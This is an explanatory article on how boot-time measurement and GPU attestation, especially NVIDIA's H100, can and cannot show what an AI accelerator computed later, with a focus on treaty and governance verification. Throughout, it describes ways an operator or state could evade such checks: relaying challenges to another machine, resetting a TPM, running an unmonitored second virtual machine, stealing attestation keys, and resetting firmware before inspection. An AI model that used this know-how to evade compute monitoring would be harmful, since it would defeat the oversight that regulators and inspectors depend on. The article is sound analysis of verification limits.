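# What boot-time measurement can and cannot prove about an AI accelerator's later computation

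## What a boot measurement is and what a verifier wants to know

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which work in servers alongside a central processor (CPU). Recent accelerators can take a cryptographic fingerprint of the low-level software they load at start-up, keep it in protected storage, and later sign a statement containing it. Engineers call the fingerprinting *measured boot* and the signed statement an *attestation report*.

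The *verifier* checks the statement and decides whether to believe a claim. The *operator* runs the server, controls its host software and often has physical access to it. The *tenant* runs programs on the server. A tenant, a regulator or a treaty inspector may act as verifier. Verifiers mostly want to know what happened in the hours or months after start-up, such as which model the chip served, whether it trained a new one, and whether anybody read the data. A boot measurement is evidence only about the start-up, so drawing conclusions about the later computation takes a further argument, which can fail in several places.

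### Hashes, signatures and the boot chain

A *hash function*, written H, turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes in the widely used SHA-256. The same data always gives the same string, even a small change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct data that produces a chosen string. A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since.

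*Firmware* is the software built into a device that starts the hardware and manages it at the lowest level. A *driver* is the program on the host computer that passes commands to a device such as a GPU. Both load in stages. On a server CPU, a small program in read-only memory runs first and loads the main firmware. The firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the core of the operating system (its kernel), and the kernel loads drivers and applications.

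Two safeguards apply to this sequence. Under *secure boot*, each stage checks that an approved party has signed the next one. Under *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next one and records the hash before handing over control. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) notes that secure boot halts the machine on a bad result, while measured boot stores the hash and carries on. Measured boot stops nothing by itself, but it lets a remote party check the record afterwards and refuse to deal with the machine. Many systems run both.

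The first component to run is called the *root of trust*, and no earlier stage exists to check it. Because the verifier has to trust the manufacturer about this component, designers put it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

### Extending a register

On PCs and servers the record usually sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with 24 measurement registers. As Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, explain, software cannot write to these registers directly. It can only ask the TPM to *extend* one, which means replacing its value by a hash of the old value joined to the new measurement:

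new value = H(old value || H(next component))

The sign || means "written one after the other". Take a machine that measures three stages after the root of trust: a bootloader, an operating-system kernel and a driver. If the register starts at R₀, then

R₁ = H(R₀ || H(bootloader))
R₂ = H(R₁ || H(operating-system kernel))
R₃ = H(R₂ || H(driver))

In a toy version, each component has a two-digit fingerprint, and the outer H joins the two numbers and takes the remainder on division by 97. The register starts at 00, and the intact fingerprints are 41, 17 and 63. In the right-hand column, somebody has tampered with the operating-system kernel, changing its fingerprint to 18.

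| Stage measured | Intact boot | Boot with an altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 0041 → 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| Operating-system kernel | 4117 → 43 | 4118 → 44 |
| Driver | 4363 → 95 | 4463 → 01 |

The driver is the same in both columns, but the final values differ because each value depends on all the earlier ones. The altered kernel also cannot remove its own trace, since the bootloader recorded it before it ran. An attacker could try having the altered kernel submit a false fingerprint for the driver, chosen to bring the register back to 95. This is easy in the toy example, where a fingerprint of 60 works because 4460 also leaves a remainder of 95. With SHA-256, the same search would take on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is why a cryptographic hash is used here.

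To read the register remotely, the verifier sends a *nonce*, a random number never used before. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register values, so nobody can pass off an old answer as new. The machine also sends an event log listing each measurement. According to *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026), the verifier then checks that the signing key traces back to a trusted manufacturer, that the logged hashes belong to known components, and that replaying the log reproduces the signed values. Accelerators with attestation follow the same pattern with their own root of trust and signing key.

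Suppose that an hour after the intact boot, an attacker exploits a bug and overwrites part of the driver in memory. The register still holds 95, because its value changes only when something sends an extend command, and overwriting memory does not send one. A fresh nonce does not help, because the TPM will sign the old value again. Software can also extend registers after start-up. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes the standard Linux example, the Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes extensions to the operating-system kernel before they run. This records more loading events, but it does not record changes to code already in memory.

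Measurement works in much the same way for an *enclave*, or trusted execution environment (TEE). An enclave is a part of a processor whose memory and code the hardware protects from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. *SoK* (2022), a survey of such hardware, describes an enclave's measurement as a fingerprint of its initial state, usually built from hashes of its initial memory. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP apply the same protection to a whole virtual machine, called a *confidential virtual machine* (CVM). The CPU encrypts the CVM's memory, so the hypervisor, the operator's software for creating and managing virtual machines, handles only ciphertext.

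### From firmware to computation

The verifier wants to infer "the chip ran computation C at time t" from "the chip loaded firmware F at time 0", which requires five premises to be true.

**Coverage** means that the boot process measured everything that can affect the result. Replaying an event log can show that the log agrees with the register, but not that every component made an entry. Lacko and Švenda found no scalable method for checking this, so they built one, running Linux in a virtual machine with an emulated TPM and intercepting all the traffic between them. Across releases from 2020 to 2025 of systemd, the program that manages start-up on many Linux systems, they found wide differences in what systems measured, undocumented changes, and inconsistencies bad enough to prevent reliable attestation on some set-ups. These were ordinary systems with no attacker present. Settings such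 as feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments can also change what a program does without changing its hash. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Gloria Z (2026) considers gaps of this sort perhaps the most likely way for such schemes to fail.

**Persistence** means that what the boot process measured stayed unchanged until time t. Shi, Perrig and Van Doorn observed in *BIND* that TPM-style attestation gives only load-time guarantees and cannot detect when an attacker subverts a running program. In *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note that a device may sign values it collected long before, and that its state can change immediately after the signature. A nonce shows that the signature is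 recent, but not when the device took the measurement.

The constraint premise is that the measured code permits only the claimed kind of computation. This premise can fail without an attack. General-purpose GPU firmware and drivers run whatever programs users give them, so a flawless measurement of both is equally compatible with serving a chatbot, training a new model and simulating the weather. The measurement is informative about C only if F itself rules out some computations, as would software that can serve only one particular model, or firmware that logs each workload. Shi and colleagues proposed attesting to the computation more directly by hashing a critical piece of code just before it runs, isolating it while it runs, and signing its output together with the hash.

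Attestation depends on keeping the signing key secret, so that only the genuine device can sign reports. Gloria Z notes that anyone who obtains a device's attestation key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports for any measurement without touching the chip. This risk begins in the factory. Birkholz and colleagues treat the process that installs keys as a separate target for attack, particularly where the manufacturer generates the key outside the device and copies it in.

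A verifier needs to know that the report comes from the machine doing the work, a property called **binding**. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* describes how this can fail in a cuckoo attack. Malware on the machine forwards the verifier's challenge to a second machine, which the attacker owns and which runs approved software. The second machine then returns a genuine report. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that the key belongs to some TPM, not which computer that TPM is in. Parno considered timing the reply to detect the forwarding but found it hopeless, because a TPM of the period took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times.

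The effect of a failure depends on which premise fails. If persistence or constraint fails, the report is still true but no longer relevant. If binding fails, the report is true of a different machine. If key secrecy fails, the verifier has no evidence to reason from, because the attacker can sign any record, including one that appears to establish the other four premises.

### Three attackers

Which premises are in danger depends on who might want to cheat and what they can reach.

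A *program running on the GPU* has the least access. It arrives after boot and has to find a bug in the firmware or driver to gain more, so it mainly threatens the persistence premise. Where constraint does not hold, however, it can perform a forbidden computation without attacking anything.

An *operator controlling the host software* decides what the server loads, when it restarts, and which messages pass to and from the chip. With this control, the operator can exploit gaps in coverage or relay a challenge to another machine, and can sometimes obtain the keys. Gloria Z cites Plundervolt, an attack that used a software control for CPU voltage, meant for performance tuning, to cause computing errors that leaked keys.

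Someone with *physical access* can bypass the software. Lacko and Švenda review attacks that force a separate TPM chip to reset while the computer keeps running. In the toy example, the register returns to 00, the attacker submits 41, 17 and 63, and the chip signs a 95 that describes nothing on the machine. The attack violates the assumption that the register resets only when the machine does, and leaves the hash function intact. Other attackers read the wiring between chips or disturb the power supply to extract secrets. TPMs were never meant to withstand such attacks. Osborn and Challener recall a design target of at most one dollar per PC, and Parno concludes that nobody can trust a TPM in an adversary's physical possession.

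Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, instead sorts adversaries by resources into commercial firms, non-state groups and nation-states. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear safeguards do, because tampering can't be made impossible. A state that hosts its own data centres ranks highest under both classifications, since it also has physical access to everything in them.

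### The tenant's question and the inspector's

Enclaves and their attestation were developed for tenants who want to keep secrets from the operator. The tenant chose the software and so knows which hash to expect, but worries that the operator will read the data or secretly alter the program. The tenant can withhold the data or its decryption key until a satisfactory report arrives. If none does, the tenant can go elsewhere without having exposed the data.

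An inspector has a harder problem, because the tenant and the operator are both under suspicion and may be the same organisation. The inspector did not write the software, so a matching hash identifies it without showing what it does. Nor can the inspector apply pressure by withholding data, since the inspected party supplies its own. The inspector also wants to know what the machines did besides the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, divides the task into verifying that declared uses of computing power are as claimed and verifying that there are no undeclared ones.

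An attestation report can help a verifier check declared uses, but it is poorly suited to finding undeclared ones because it is evidence about only one deployment. An operator can let the inspector check a compliant confidential virtual machine (CVM), then start a second one on the same machine that bypasses all monitoring. The hidden share need not be large to matter. Gloria Z considers a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, where 1% of the capacity is unaccounted for. That 1% would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI, in about 100 days.

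Governance proposals still rely on attestation, largely because the alternatives are weak or intrusive. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari finds that neither the Act nor recent American and British arrangements included an independent technical check on developers' reported figures. Chips are a natural place to add one. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, and that a chip with its own key could sign measurements of its workload without exposing the model or the data to the inspector. Cryptographic proofs of the computation would be stronger evidence, but according to Gloria Z they make running a model several orders of magnitude slower. Secure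 boot and confidential computing already ship in commercial products. Baker and colleagues count such on-chip features as one of six layers of verification, alongside network taps, power sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that a determined state could get around the on-chip layer until there is substantial further research.

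## Reading a GPU's attestation report

NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre GPU, can sign a report on its own firmware and settings. The report is part of *GPU confidential computing*, a mode that extends a CVM's protection from the CPU to the GPU. Before any sensitive work starts, a verifier program, often inside the CVM, requests the report, checks it against files NVIDIA publishes, and accepts or rejects the GPU.

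NVIDIA publishes overviews of this procedure but few specifications. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the details in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They added logging code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, swapped in modified libraries to observe the closed-source software indirectly, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. Some of their account is therefore inference, and other public sources contradict parts of it.

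### From power-on to running firmware

The H100 contains several small processors that manage the chip and do none of the AI arithmetic. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) runs first, starting from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power. Some boards also carry a separate security chip. According to an answer in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller...*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, this chip checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP's read-only code checks it again.

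Next comes the GPU System Processor (GSP), which initialises the GPU and manages its resources. Its firmware comes from outside the card, bundled with the driver, which in confidential mode runs inside the CVM. Gu and colleagues and the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describe largely the same sequence:

1. The driver places two firmware images in ordinary, unprotected system memory. One is a small first-stage program and the other is the GSP's main firmware.
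2. The driver sends the FSP a message containing the address of the first-stage program, its hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and starts the first-stage program.
4. The first-stage program copies the main firmware into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.

An operator may be able to alter the images while they sit in unprotected memory, so the GPU should refuse any image that NVIDIA did not sign. The public key arrives in the same message as the image, so it is useful only if the FSP can recognise it as NVIDIA's. The kernel documentation does not explain how the FSP does this. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that once the firmware has loaded, hardware prevents any modification until the next reset. For the GPU's own firmware, the persistence premise depends on this assurance, but the company's white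 paper does not explain the mechanism.

### The signing key

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique *device identity key* into the GPU's fuses, which nobody can rewrite. The GPU does not sign reports with this key. At start-up it mixes the fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an *attestation key*, and signs with that:

attestation key = derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

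The attestation key changes if any of the firmware in the formula changes. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the verifier checks that a firmware identifier in this certificate agrees with the report. Attackers who started the GPU with altered firmware would get a key and certificate that reveal the change, provided the altered firmware is part of the formula. This protection fails if the fused secret leaks, because anyone who has it could compute the attestation key for any firmware.

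It is unclear which processor does the signing. Gu and colleagues infer from patents that it is SEC2, a third security processor, which also decrypts data arriving from the CPU. The forum answer, which they attribute to an NVIDIA engineer, assigns the signing to part of the GSP's firmware. Gu and colleagues consider the location unimportant for security, because the user has to trust all these processors anyway. That is reasonable for a tenant, but an inspector who wanted to audit the code that handles the key would not know which code to ask for.

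### Checking the evidence

The verifier begins with a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and device identity key, and the driver supplies the other three, which lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate. Because a compromised driver could supply a false root, the verifier replaces the supplied root with its own copy. It then queries an NVIDIA server to check whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

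If the chain is sound, the verifier sends a nonce and requests the report. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash and a description of its format. It also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. According to the forum answer, the GPU keeps its measurements in extendable registers, like a TPM's.

To check the hashes, the verifier uses the version numbers to fetch two signed files from NVIDIA that list the allowed values. These files are called *reference integrity manifests*, and there is one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. The verifier checks their signatures and compares the records with the allowed values. If any record doesn't match, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the company can revoke a manifest's certificate by placing it on hold, but clients can choose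 to accept certificates with this status, so two verifiers with different settings can reach different verdicts on the same report.

When all the checks pass, the user can mark the GPU as *ready*. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs using CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, can run only after successful attestation. The security company CENSUS, which tested H100s on Google Cloud for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), had to mark the GPU ready after every reboot and found that the attestation report does not include the ready state. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* says that setting it requires administrator rights. The ready state helps protect a tenant from starting work on an unchecked GPU, but it gives an inspector little assurance, because the inspected party administers the virtual machine and sets the state itself.

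### What the report covers

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results a verifier can obtain. Version 3.0 has 31 entries for each GPU, most of them about the check itself, such as whether a signature is valid. The table combines this list with details about the measurements from Gu and colleagues, CENSUS and NVIDIA's developer forum.

| Subject | Covered? | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Hardware model, unique identifier, status of the certificates |
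| GPU firmware | Yes | Whether the VBIOS and the firmware delivered by the driver match NVIDIA's values |
| Configuration | Yes | Whether fuses and other measured settings match NVIDIA's values |
| Versions | Yes | Version numbers of the driver and VBIOS |
| Mode | Yes | Whether secure boot and debugging are on, and whether the measured settings fit confidential mode |
| Code of the driver on the CPU | No | Only a version number |
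| Ready state | No | Nothing |
| GPU kernels (the user's programs) | No | Nothing |
| Model weights | No | Nothing |
| Input and output data | No | Nothing |
| Amount of work done | No | Nothing |

NVIDIA's term "driver measurements" is easy to misread. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on the developer forum, a user describes loading a modified driver they had compiled and finding that the GPU still passed attestation. The reply explained that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, along with the VBIOS and fuses, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly. CENSUS reached the same conclusion and warned that a malicious driver could interfere with the encryption keys it sets up with the GPU. This leaves a gap in the coverage premise, so the verifier needs evidence about the driver from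 the CPU side.

The other term, "runtime measurements", is NVIDIA's name for the values that the GPU returns, as opposed to the "golden" values in the reference files. It does not refer to monitoring the programs that users run. NVIDIA publishes one set of allowed values for each firmware version, without knowing what anyone will compute, so a record that varied with the user's program could not reliably match them. Two H100s with identical firmware and settings can return the same records for comparison while running different programs.

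### The register scan

Gu and colleagues also tested how well confidential mode shields the GPU from its host. A GPU's control registers hold its settings and status. Normally, a host administrator can read and change them through a 16 MB range of addresses. Confidential mode turns on a hardware filter that blocks most of this access but leaves some registers open for managing the GPU. NVIDIA does not document which registers stay open or what they do.

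To simulate an attacker on the host, the team wrote a program that read the whole range four bytes at a time, in 4,194,304 reads. They ran it on an H100 with confidential mode off and with it on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

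The number of fields returning a value fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, so the filter clearly hides a lot. A zero can mean either a blocked register or an address with nothing behind it, and neither an attacker nor the researchers could tell which. The researchers also could not find out what most of the 1,042 open fields are for. These fields may be harmless, like a temperature reading, but the researchers considered them a security concern and called on NVIDIA to explain what they do and why they need to stay open. The scan only read the registers, so it does not show whether the host can change anything through them, and it covered one GPU model with one version of the VBIOS.

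These fields are relevant to the persistence premise. A passing report is evidence that the GPU started with the right firmware and settings. If an open register let the host change a setting after startup, a verifier would need to know whether any of the 64 records would reflect the change, and only NVIDIA has the documentation to answer that.

Closed firmware and software also limited the rest of the study. The team could not log the handover between the GSP and SEC2 because it takes place inside the chip. Closed-source CUDA software handles most of the process of launching a user's programs, so Gu and colleagues rated the protection of that path as unknown and offered only what they called reasoned speculation about how it works.

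### When the values do not match

lripoll96 (2026), in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, describes a failure with no sign of an attack. This user was running H100s on Google Cloud in CVMs protected by Intel TDX. On 19 February 2026 a virtual machine rebooted and its GPU then failed attestation. Stopping the machine completely and starting it again solved the problem. On 1 March a freshly started machine passed, but the next day it rebooted automatically and failed again.

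Both times, the only mismatch was in record 9. NVIDIA's reference value begins 4b3ed0f8, but the GPU returned a value beginning c80a9b62. The signature, nonce, certificates and version numbers were all in order. Further reboots did not fix the mismatch. The fields for secure boot and debugging were blank, which lripoll96 attributed to a known NVIDIA fault, so they could not help narrow down the cause.

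The GPU returned the same wrong value on both dates, which suggests a repeatable cause rather than random corruption. The user asked what record 9 measures and why a reboot changes it, but had found no explanation. Rebooting the virtual machine may not fully reset the GPU, so that some registers keep their old values and the firmware extends them a second time. In the previous section's toy example, running the same three intact stages again from 95 instead of 00 takes the register through 35 and 25 to 41, although no component has changed. An incomplete reset would fit the pattern that lripoll96 saw, but this is a conjecture.

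An NVIDIA advisory describes another harmless cause of attestation failure. To keep some Hopper GPUs with faulty memory channels in service, NVIDIA permanently switches off those channels by programming fuses, which changes the GPU's measurements. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognise the new values as legitimate, so attestation can fail until the user upgrades the driver. NVIDIA stresses that such failures are not a security vulnerability. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a check can also fail because the verifier finds no reference file for the driver or VBIOS version in use.

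A mismatch therefore shows only that the GPU is in a state missing from the verifier's list of allowed values. A tenant can restart the machine and try again. But if a site restarts 10,000 GPUs and one in a thousand fails for a harmless reason, an inspector has ten alarms to investigate, any of which could be real. The inspector could reduce the number of alarms by ignoring a record that often fails, but a cheating operator could then change what that record measures without being detected by it. Without documentation of what the record measures, the inspector cannot judge how large such a change could be.

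### Dependence on NVIDIA

On its attestation pages, NVIDIA describes attestation as independent confirmation that a system is authentic and unmodified. The check is independent of the operator but depends at every step on NVIDIA, which designs the chip, writes and signs the firmware, issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation server. A verifier can send the evidence to NVIDIA's remote attestation service or run the comparison locally, but even a local comparison relies on NVIDIA's servers for reference values and revocation status. CENSUS lists this reliance on vendor-run services as a limitation, along with firmware that outsiders cannot verify.

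A match with the reference values shows that the GPU loaded firmware that NVIDIA released. Outsiders cannot readily examine that firmware because NVIDIA keeps most of the relevant code closed. The forum user whose modified driver passed the check also asked for a way to reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, but the reply did not give one.

Anyone who rents an H100 has already decided to trust NVIDIA, so they may not mind depending on it for attestation, but the parties to a treaty might. NVIDIA, or a government with power over it, could in principle make a compliant site fail attestation by revoking a certificate, or approve firmware with functions that the inspected state doesn't know about. Outside review of the firmware would reduce the risk of hidden functions, but the revocation risk would remain as long as one company decides which certificates are valid.

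### What Blackwell changes

Blackwell is the GPU generation after Hopper. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that the attestation process and resulting claims for a single GPU are identical to Hopper's. The start-up sequence may differ slightly. Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, but the Linux kernel documentation describes a single sequence for both generations that does not involve SEC2.

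The larger differences between Hopper and Blackwell are in how groups of GPUs are connected and protected. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* explains that on Hopper, an operator can assign eight GPUs to one CVM, and the verifier then also checks the switches that link the GPUs and whether the layout is as expected. Data passing between those GPUs is unencrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that Blackwell encrypts it, and that with a compatible CPU, Blackwell can also use a faster protected connection to the CVM. These features make it harder to intercept a tenant's data, but they add nothing to the attestation report about which GPU kernels ran, which model they used or how much work they did.

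## The gap between checking a machine and using it

A *time-of-check to time-of-use gap* is the interval between measuring a state and relying on it. On an H100, the check happens at start-up and the use may come weeks later, so the persistence premise has to hold for the whole interval. NVIDIA says that hardware locks the firmware until the next reset. If the lock works as described, the premise would hold for the firmware itself. The attestation report does not test the lock, because a GPU that signs its boot hashes would return the same hashes after someone had bypassed the lock.

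### A recent signature on an old measurement

A nonce shows that a signature is recent, but not when the signed measurement was taken. The draft internet standard *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bootloader's hash, which normally changes only when somebody updates the bootloader, however often a verifier asks for it.

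Birkholz and colleagues give the arithmetic. The age of a measurement when the verifier judges it is at most

(time of judging − time the nonce was sent) + (time of signing − time of measuring)

Suppose a GPU hashed its firmware at 09:00 on 1 March. At 09:00 on 22 March, a verifier sends a nonce, and it judges the reply two seconds later. The verifier can time those two seconds with its own clock, but the hash is 21 days old, and the verifier has to rely on the device for that age. A compromised device could understate it. Even an accurate age would help only a little, because it wouldn't show what happened on the device since the hash was taken.

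A device that hashed its live memory on request would bring the second bracket close to zero. The hash would still reflect the memory's contents at only one moment, so an attacker could alter the memory earlier and restore it before the device computed the hash.

### A definition that covers the whole interval

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, gave what they believe was the first formal treatment of this problem. Their paper covers microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers inside sensors and appliances. In one example, an attacker changes the software on a sensor that meters a city's electricity use, so that it gives false readings, and restores the approved version just before the daily check. Keeping the schedule secret does not help much, because the request for a check arrives over the network, and malware on the sensor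 can erase itself when it detects the request.

Their definition takes the form of a game:

1. The verifier picks a starting time t₀.
2. The attacker gets full control of the device's software and may run its attestation function at will.
3. At a later time t₁, the verifier sends a nonce.
4. The attacker wins by returning a response that the verifier accepts for the expected memory contents M, although the memory differed from M at some moment between t₀ and t₁.

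A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. To check the past two hours, the verifier sets t₀ two hours before t₁. If the scheme relies on a boot hash, an attacker can win by changing the memory after start-up. Hashing live memory is better, but an attacker can still win by changing the memory and restoring it before the hash is taken.

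The RATA design adds a small circuit that watches the processor's memory signals. Whenever the processor, or a peripheral with direct access to memory, writes to program memory, the circuit stores the current time in a protected location. If software tries to write to that location, the device resets. The response to the verifier covers both the program and the stored time, so the verifier can check that the memory matches M and last changed before t₀. Malware cannot hide by erasing itself, because erasing also writes to program memory and updates the stored time.

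Many microcontrollers have no reliable clock, so a second version stores the verifier's nonce instead of the time. After any write, the next authenticated nonce replaces the stored one. If an old nonce is still there, no write has occurred since the exchange that supplied it.

The circuit adds little hardware. On a Texas Instruments MSP430 microcontroller, the version with a clock added 1.4% to both the logic and the registers, and the version without one added 3.8% to the logic and 4.8% to the registers. When nothing has changed, the device can also save time by authenticating only the 32-byte record, which is about ten times faster than hashing 4 KB of program memory.

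This design would be much harder to fit to a GPU. The target devices have about 64 KB of addressable memory and run code only from the part reserved for programs, where writes are rare. A data-centre GPU has tens of gigabytes, and users load new programs into it all the time. NVIDIA GPU memory also has no permission bit to keep data from running as code (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, *WarpGuard*), so the circuit could not watch only the code. A last-changed time for the whole memory would update constantly and be useless.

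A record covering only the firmware of the GPU's management processors is more promising. That firmware should never change between resets, so a verifier could use the record to check that NVIDIA's lock works, which for now it has to assume. Only NVIDIA could build such a record, and it would miss attacks that redirect existing code without altering it, which fall outside the 2020 definition. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon also assume that nobody tampers with the hardware, which is a strong assumption when the operator is the suspect.

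### A key that outlived the firmware it depended on

*A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber, 2022) identifies a class of device on which a restart does not close the gap, even though the device hashes everything again. DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is an industry standard for microcontrollers too simple to justify a TPM. Like the H100, a DICE device derives its attestation key at each start from its own secret and the hashes of its firmware, so altered firmware should produce a key that the verifier rejects.

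The scheme assumes that a device using the valid key must have started with the valid firmware. This assumption failed because the key is readable while the device runs and is the same at every start. The top firmware layer, which runs the application and handles network communication, holds the key in ordinary memory. Malware that takes over this layer after a clean start can save the key and keep using it after a restart, even though the device is no longer running the approved firmware.

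The team demonstrated this on the nRF52840, a Bluetooth microcontroller, using a memory bug they had deliberately introduced. The device kept passing attestation with altered firmware. Chips in this class have few defences against such bugs. In a survey the team cites of 20 operating systems for these chips, three could stop data from running as code and none could randomise the layout of memory. The study did not cover more powerful machines, such as those running Linux or Windows.

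Hristozov and colleagues favour two defences. The first adds a value unique to each start, such as a counter or a nonce sent before the reset, when deriving the key, so a stolen key stops working at the next restart. The second attests immediately after start-up, before the device opens any network service, and then deletes the key. Both need storage that survives a restart and require a restart for every new attestation. Fixing the underlying bug would also work, but only after somebody discovers it.

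Gu and colleagues mention no input to the H100's key that is unique to each start. If there is none, a stolen key would work until the measured firmware changed. The important difference is that the H100 holds its key in a management processor, away from users' programs. An attacker would have to break into that processor first, and the 2022 attack is not evidence that this is possible.

### Resetting before use

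The simplest remedy is to reset the GPU, attest it and start work immediately. The gap is then short when the job begins but grows as the job runs, so a reset protects a ten-minute job much better than a three-month training run. More frequent resets leave less time for work, because the operator has to reload the model and resume any training from a saved copy after each one.

The verifier also needs to know that the reset happened, because malware in control of the device may prevent it. Hristozov and colleagues describe a countermeasure called an authenticated watchdog timer, which restarts the device unless it keeps receiving authenticated tokens from the verifier. The verifier can therefore force a restart by withholding the tokens. The timer needs an extra processor or an enclave, and they advise against using it where a sudden restart is dangerous, as in a car's control unit. A reset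 may also be incomplete. If the conjecture about lripoll96's mismatched record is right, rebooting a virtual machine does not fully reset an H100.

A reset destroys evidence that an inspector needs but a tenant about to start a job does not. An operator could run altered firmware for a month, reset the GPU before the inspection and present a clean report.

### Measuring live memory repeatedly

Suppose an attacker alters the firmware for ten minutes in every hour and then restores it. Once an hour, at a random moment, the verifier requests a hash of live memory. The chance that the check falls within the ten minutes is 10/60, or 1/6. If the change recurs every hour and the checks are independent, the chance of catching it at least once in n hours is

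1 − (5/6)ⁿ

which is about 98.7% for 24 hours. The table compares this with a change that lasts only ten seconds in each hour, and with a verifier that merely re-reads the boot hash.

| Time spent checking | Live hash, 10-minute change | Live hash, 10-second change | Boot hash, either change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 6 hours | 66.5% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
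| 1 week | over 99.9% | 37.3% | 0% |

These figures overstate how well the verifier detects changes. If a change happens only once, the verifier has a single 1/6 chance of catching it. That chance drops to zero if the malware can anticipate a request and restore the memory before hashing starts, or if the hash doesn't cover the altered memory.

To be certain of catching every change useful to an attacker, the verifier has to check at intervals shorter than the shortest such change. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculate how much of a microcontroller's time this would take. They suppose that the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles to arrive, do its work and leave. Hashing 4 KB of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, about half a second at 8 MHz. The device could then run its own software for at most 1/(1 + 3.6), or 21.7%, of the time and would spend the rest checking itself.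 They add that real malware may need far fewer than a million cycles, which would leave even less time for the device's own software.

*ESAU* (2026), a scheme for attesting large networks of small devices, notes that earlier studies offer no practical standard for how often to check a machine. Keylime, a framework for attesting machines with TPMs, checks every two seconds by default. ESAU uses 30 minutes to an hour, on the grounds that two seconds is too short for a large network with communication delays. Checking every two seconds produces 43,200 reports a day, but if the registers hold only boot measurements, every report will contain the same values. According to NVIDIA's developer forum, the H100 keeps its measurements in extendable registers, which suggests that checking it more often would also return the same values, though NVIDIA's public documents do not settle the matter.

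### Registers that only a reset can clear

Sampling can miss a change to memory because the earlier contents can be restored before the next check. An extendable register cannot return to an earlier value without a reset, so if something extends the register when memory changes, the change will still show in the register at the next check, however late that is.

Hristozov and colleagues describe a 2008 design of this kind by Bratus and others, for Linux machines with a TPM. Bratus's team had shown that such a machine could pass attestation after an attacker modified code that the TPM had already measured. Their remedy uses the memory-management unit, which controls a processor's access to memory, to intercept any write to measured memory. A protected routine then extends a TPM register. In the toy example from the first section, the register holds 95 after an intact boot. If the routine records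 a fingerprint of 20, the register changes to 14, because 9520 leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 97. The register stays at 14 even if the attacker then restores the code, so a verifier expecting 95 will detect the change even if it next checks a month later.

The attacker must not be able to reach the routine that records changes. The routine also records legitimate changes, so every update requires a reset or a new expected value. Attacks that reset a TPM while the computer keeps running would also erase the record.

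A device can instead alert the verifier when something changes. Many server components report their measurements using SPDM, a protocol from the industry body DMTF. DMTF's *SPDM v1.3 Overview* (2023) says that version 1.3 lets a device notify the other side that a measurement has changed since it was reported. Hardware has been slow to adopt this version. For its network cards, NVIDIA (2025) documents version 1.1, which has no such notices. An operator who controls the host could also block a notice on its way to a remote inspector, so the inspector would have to treat silence as suspicious.

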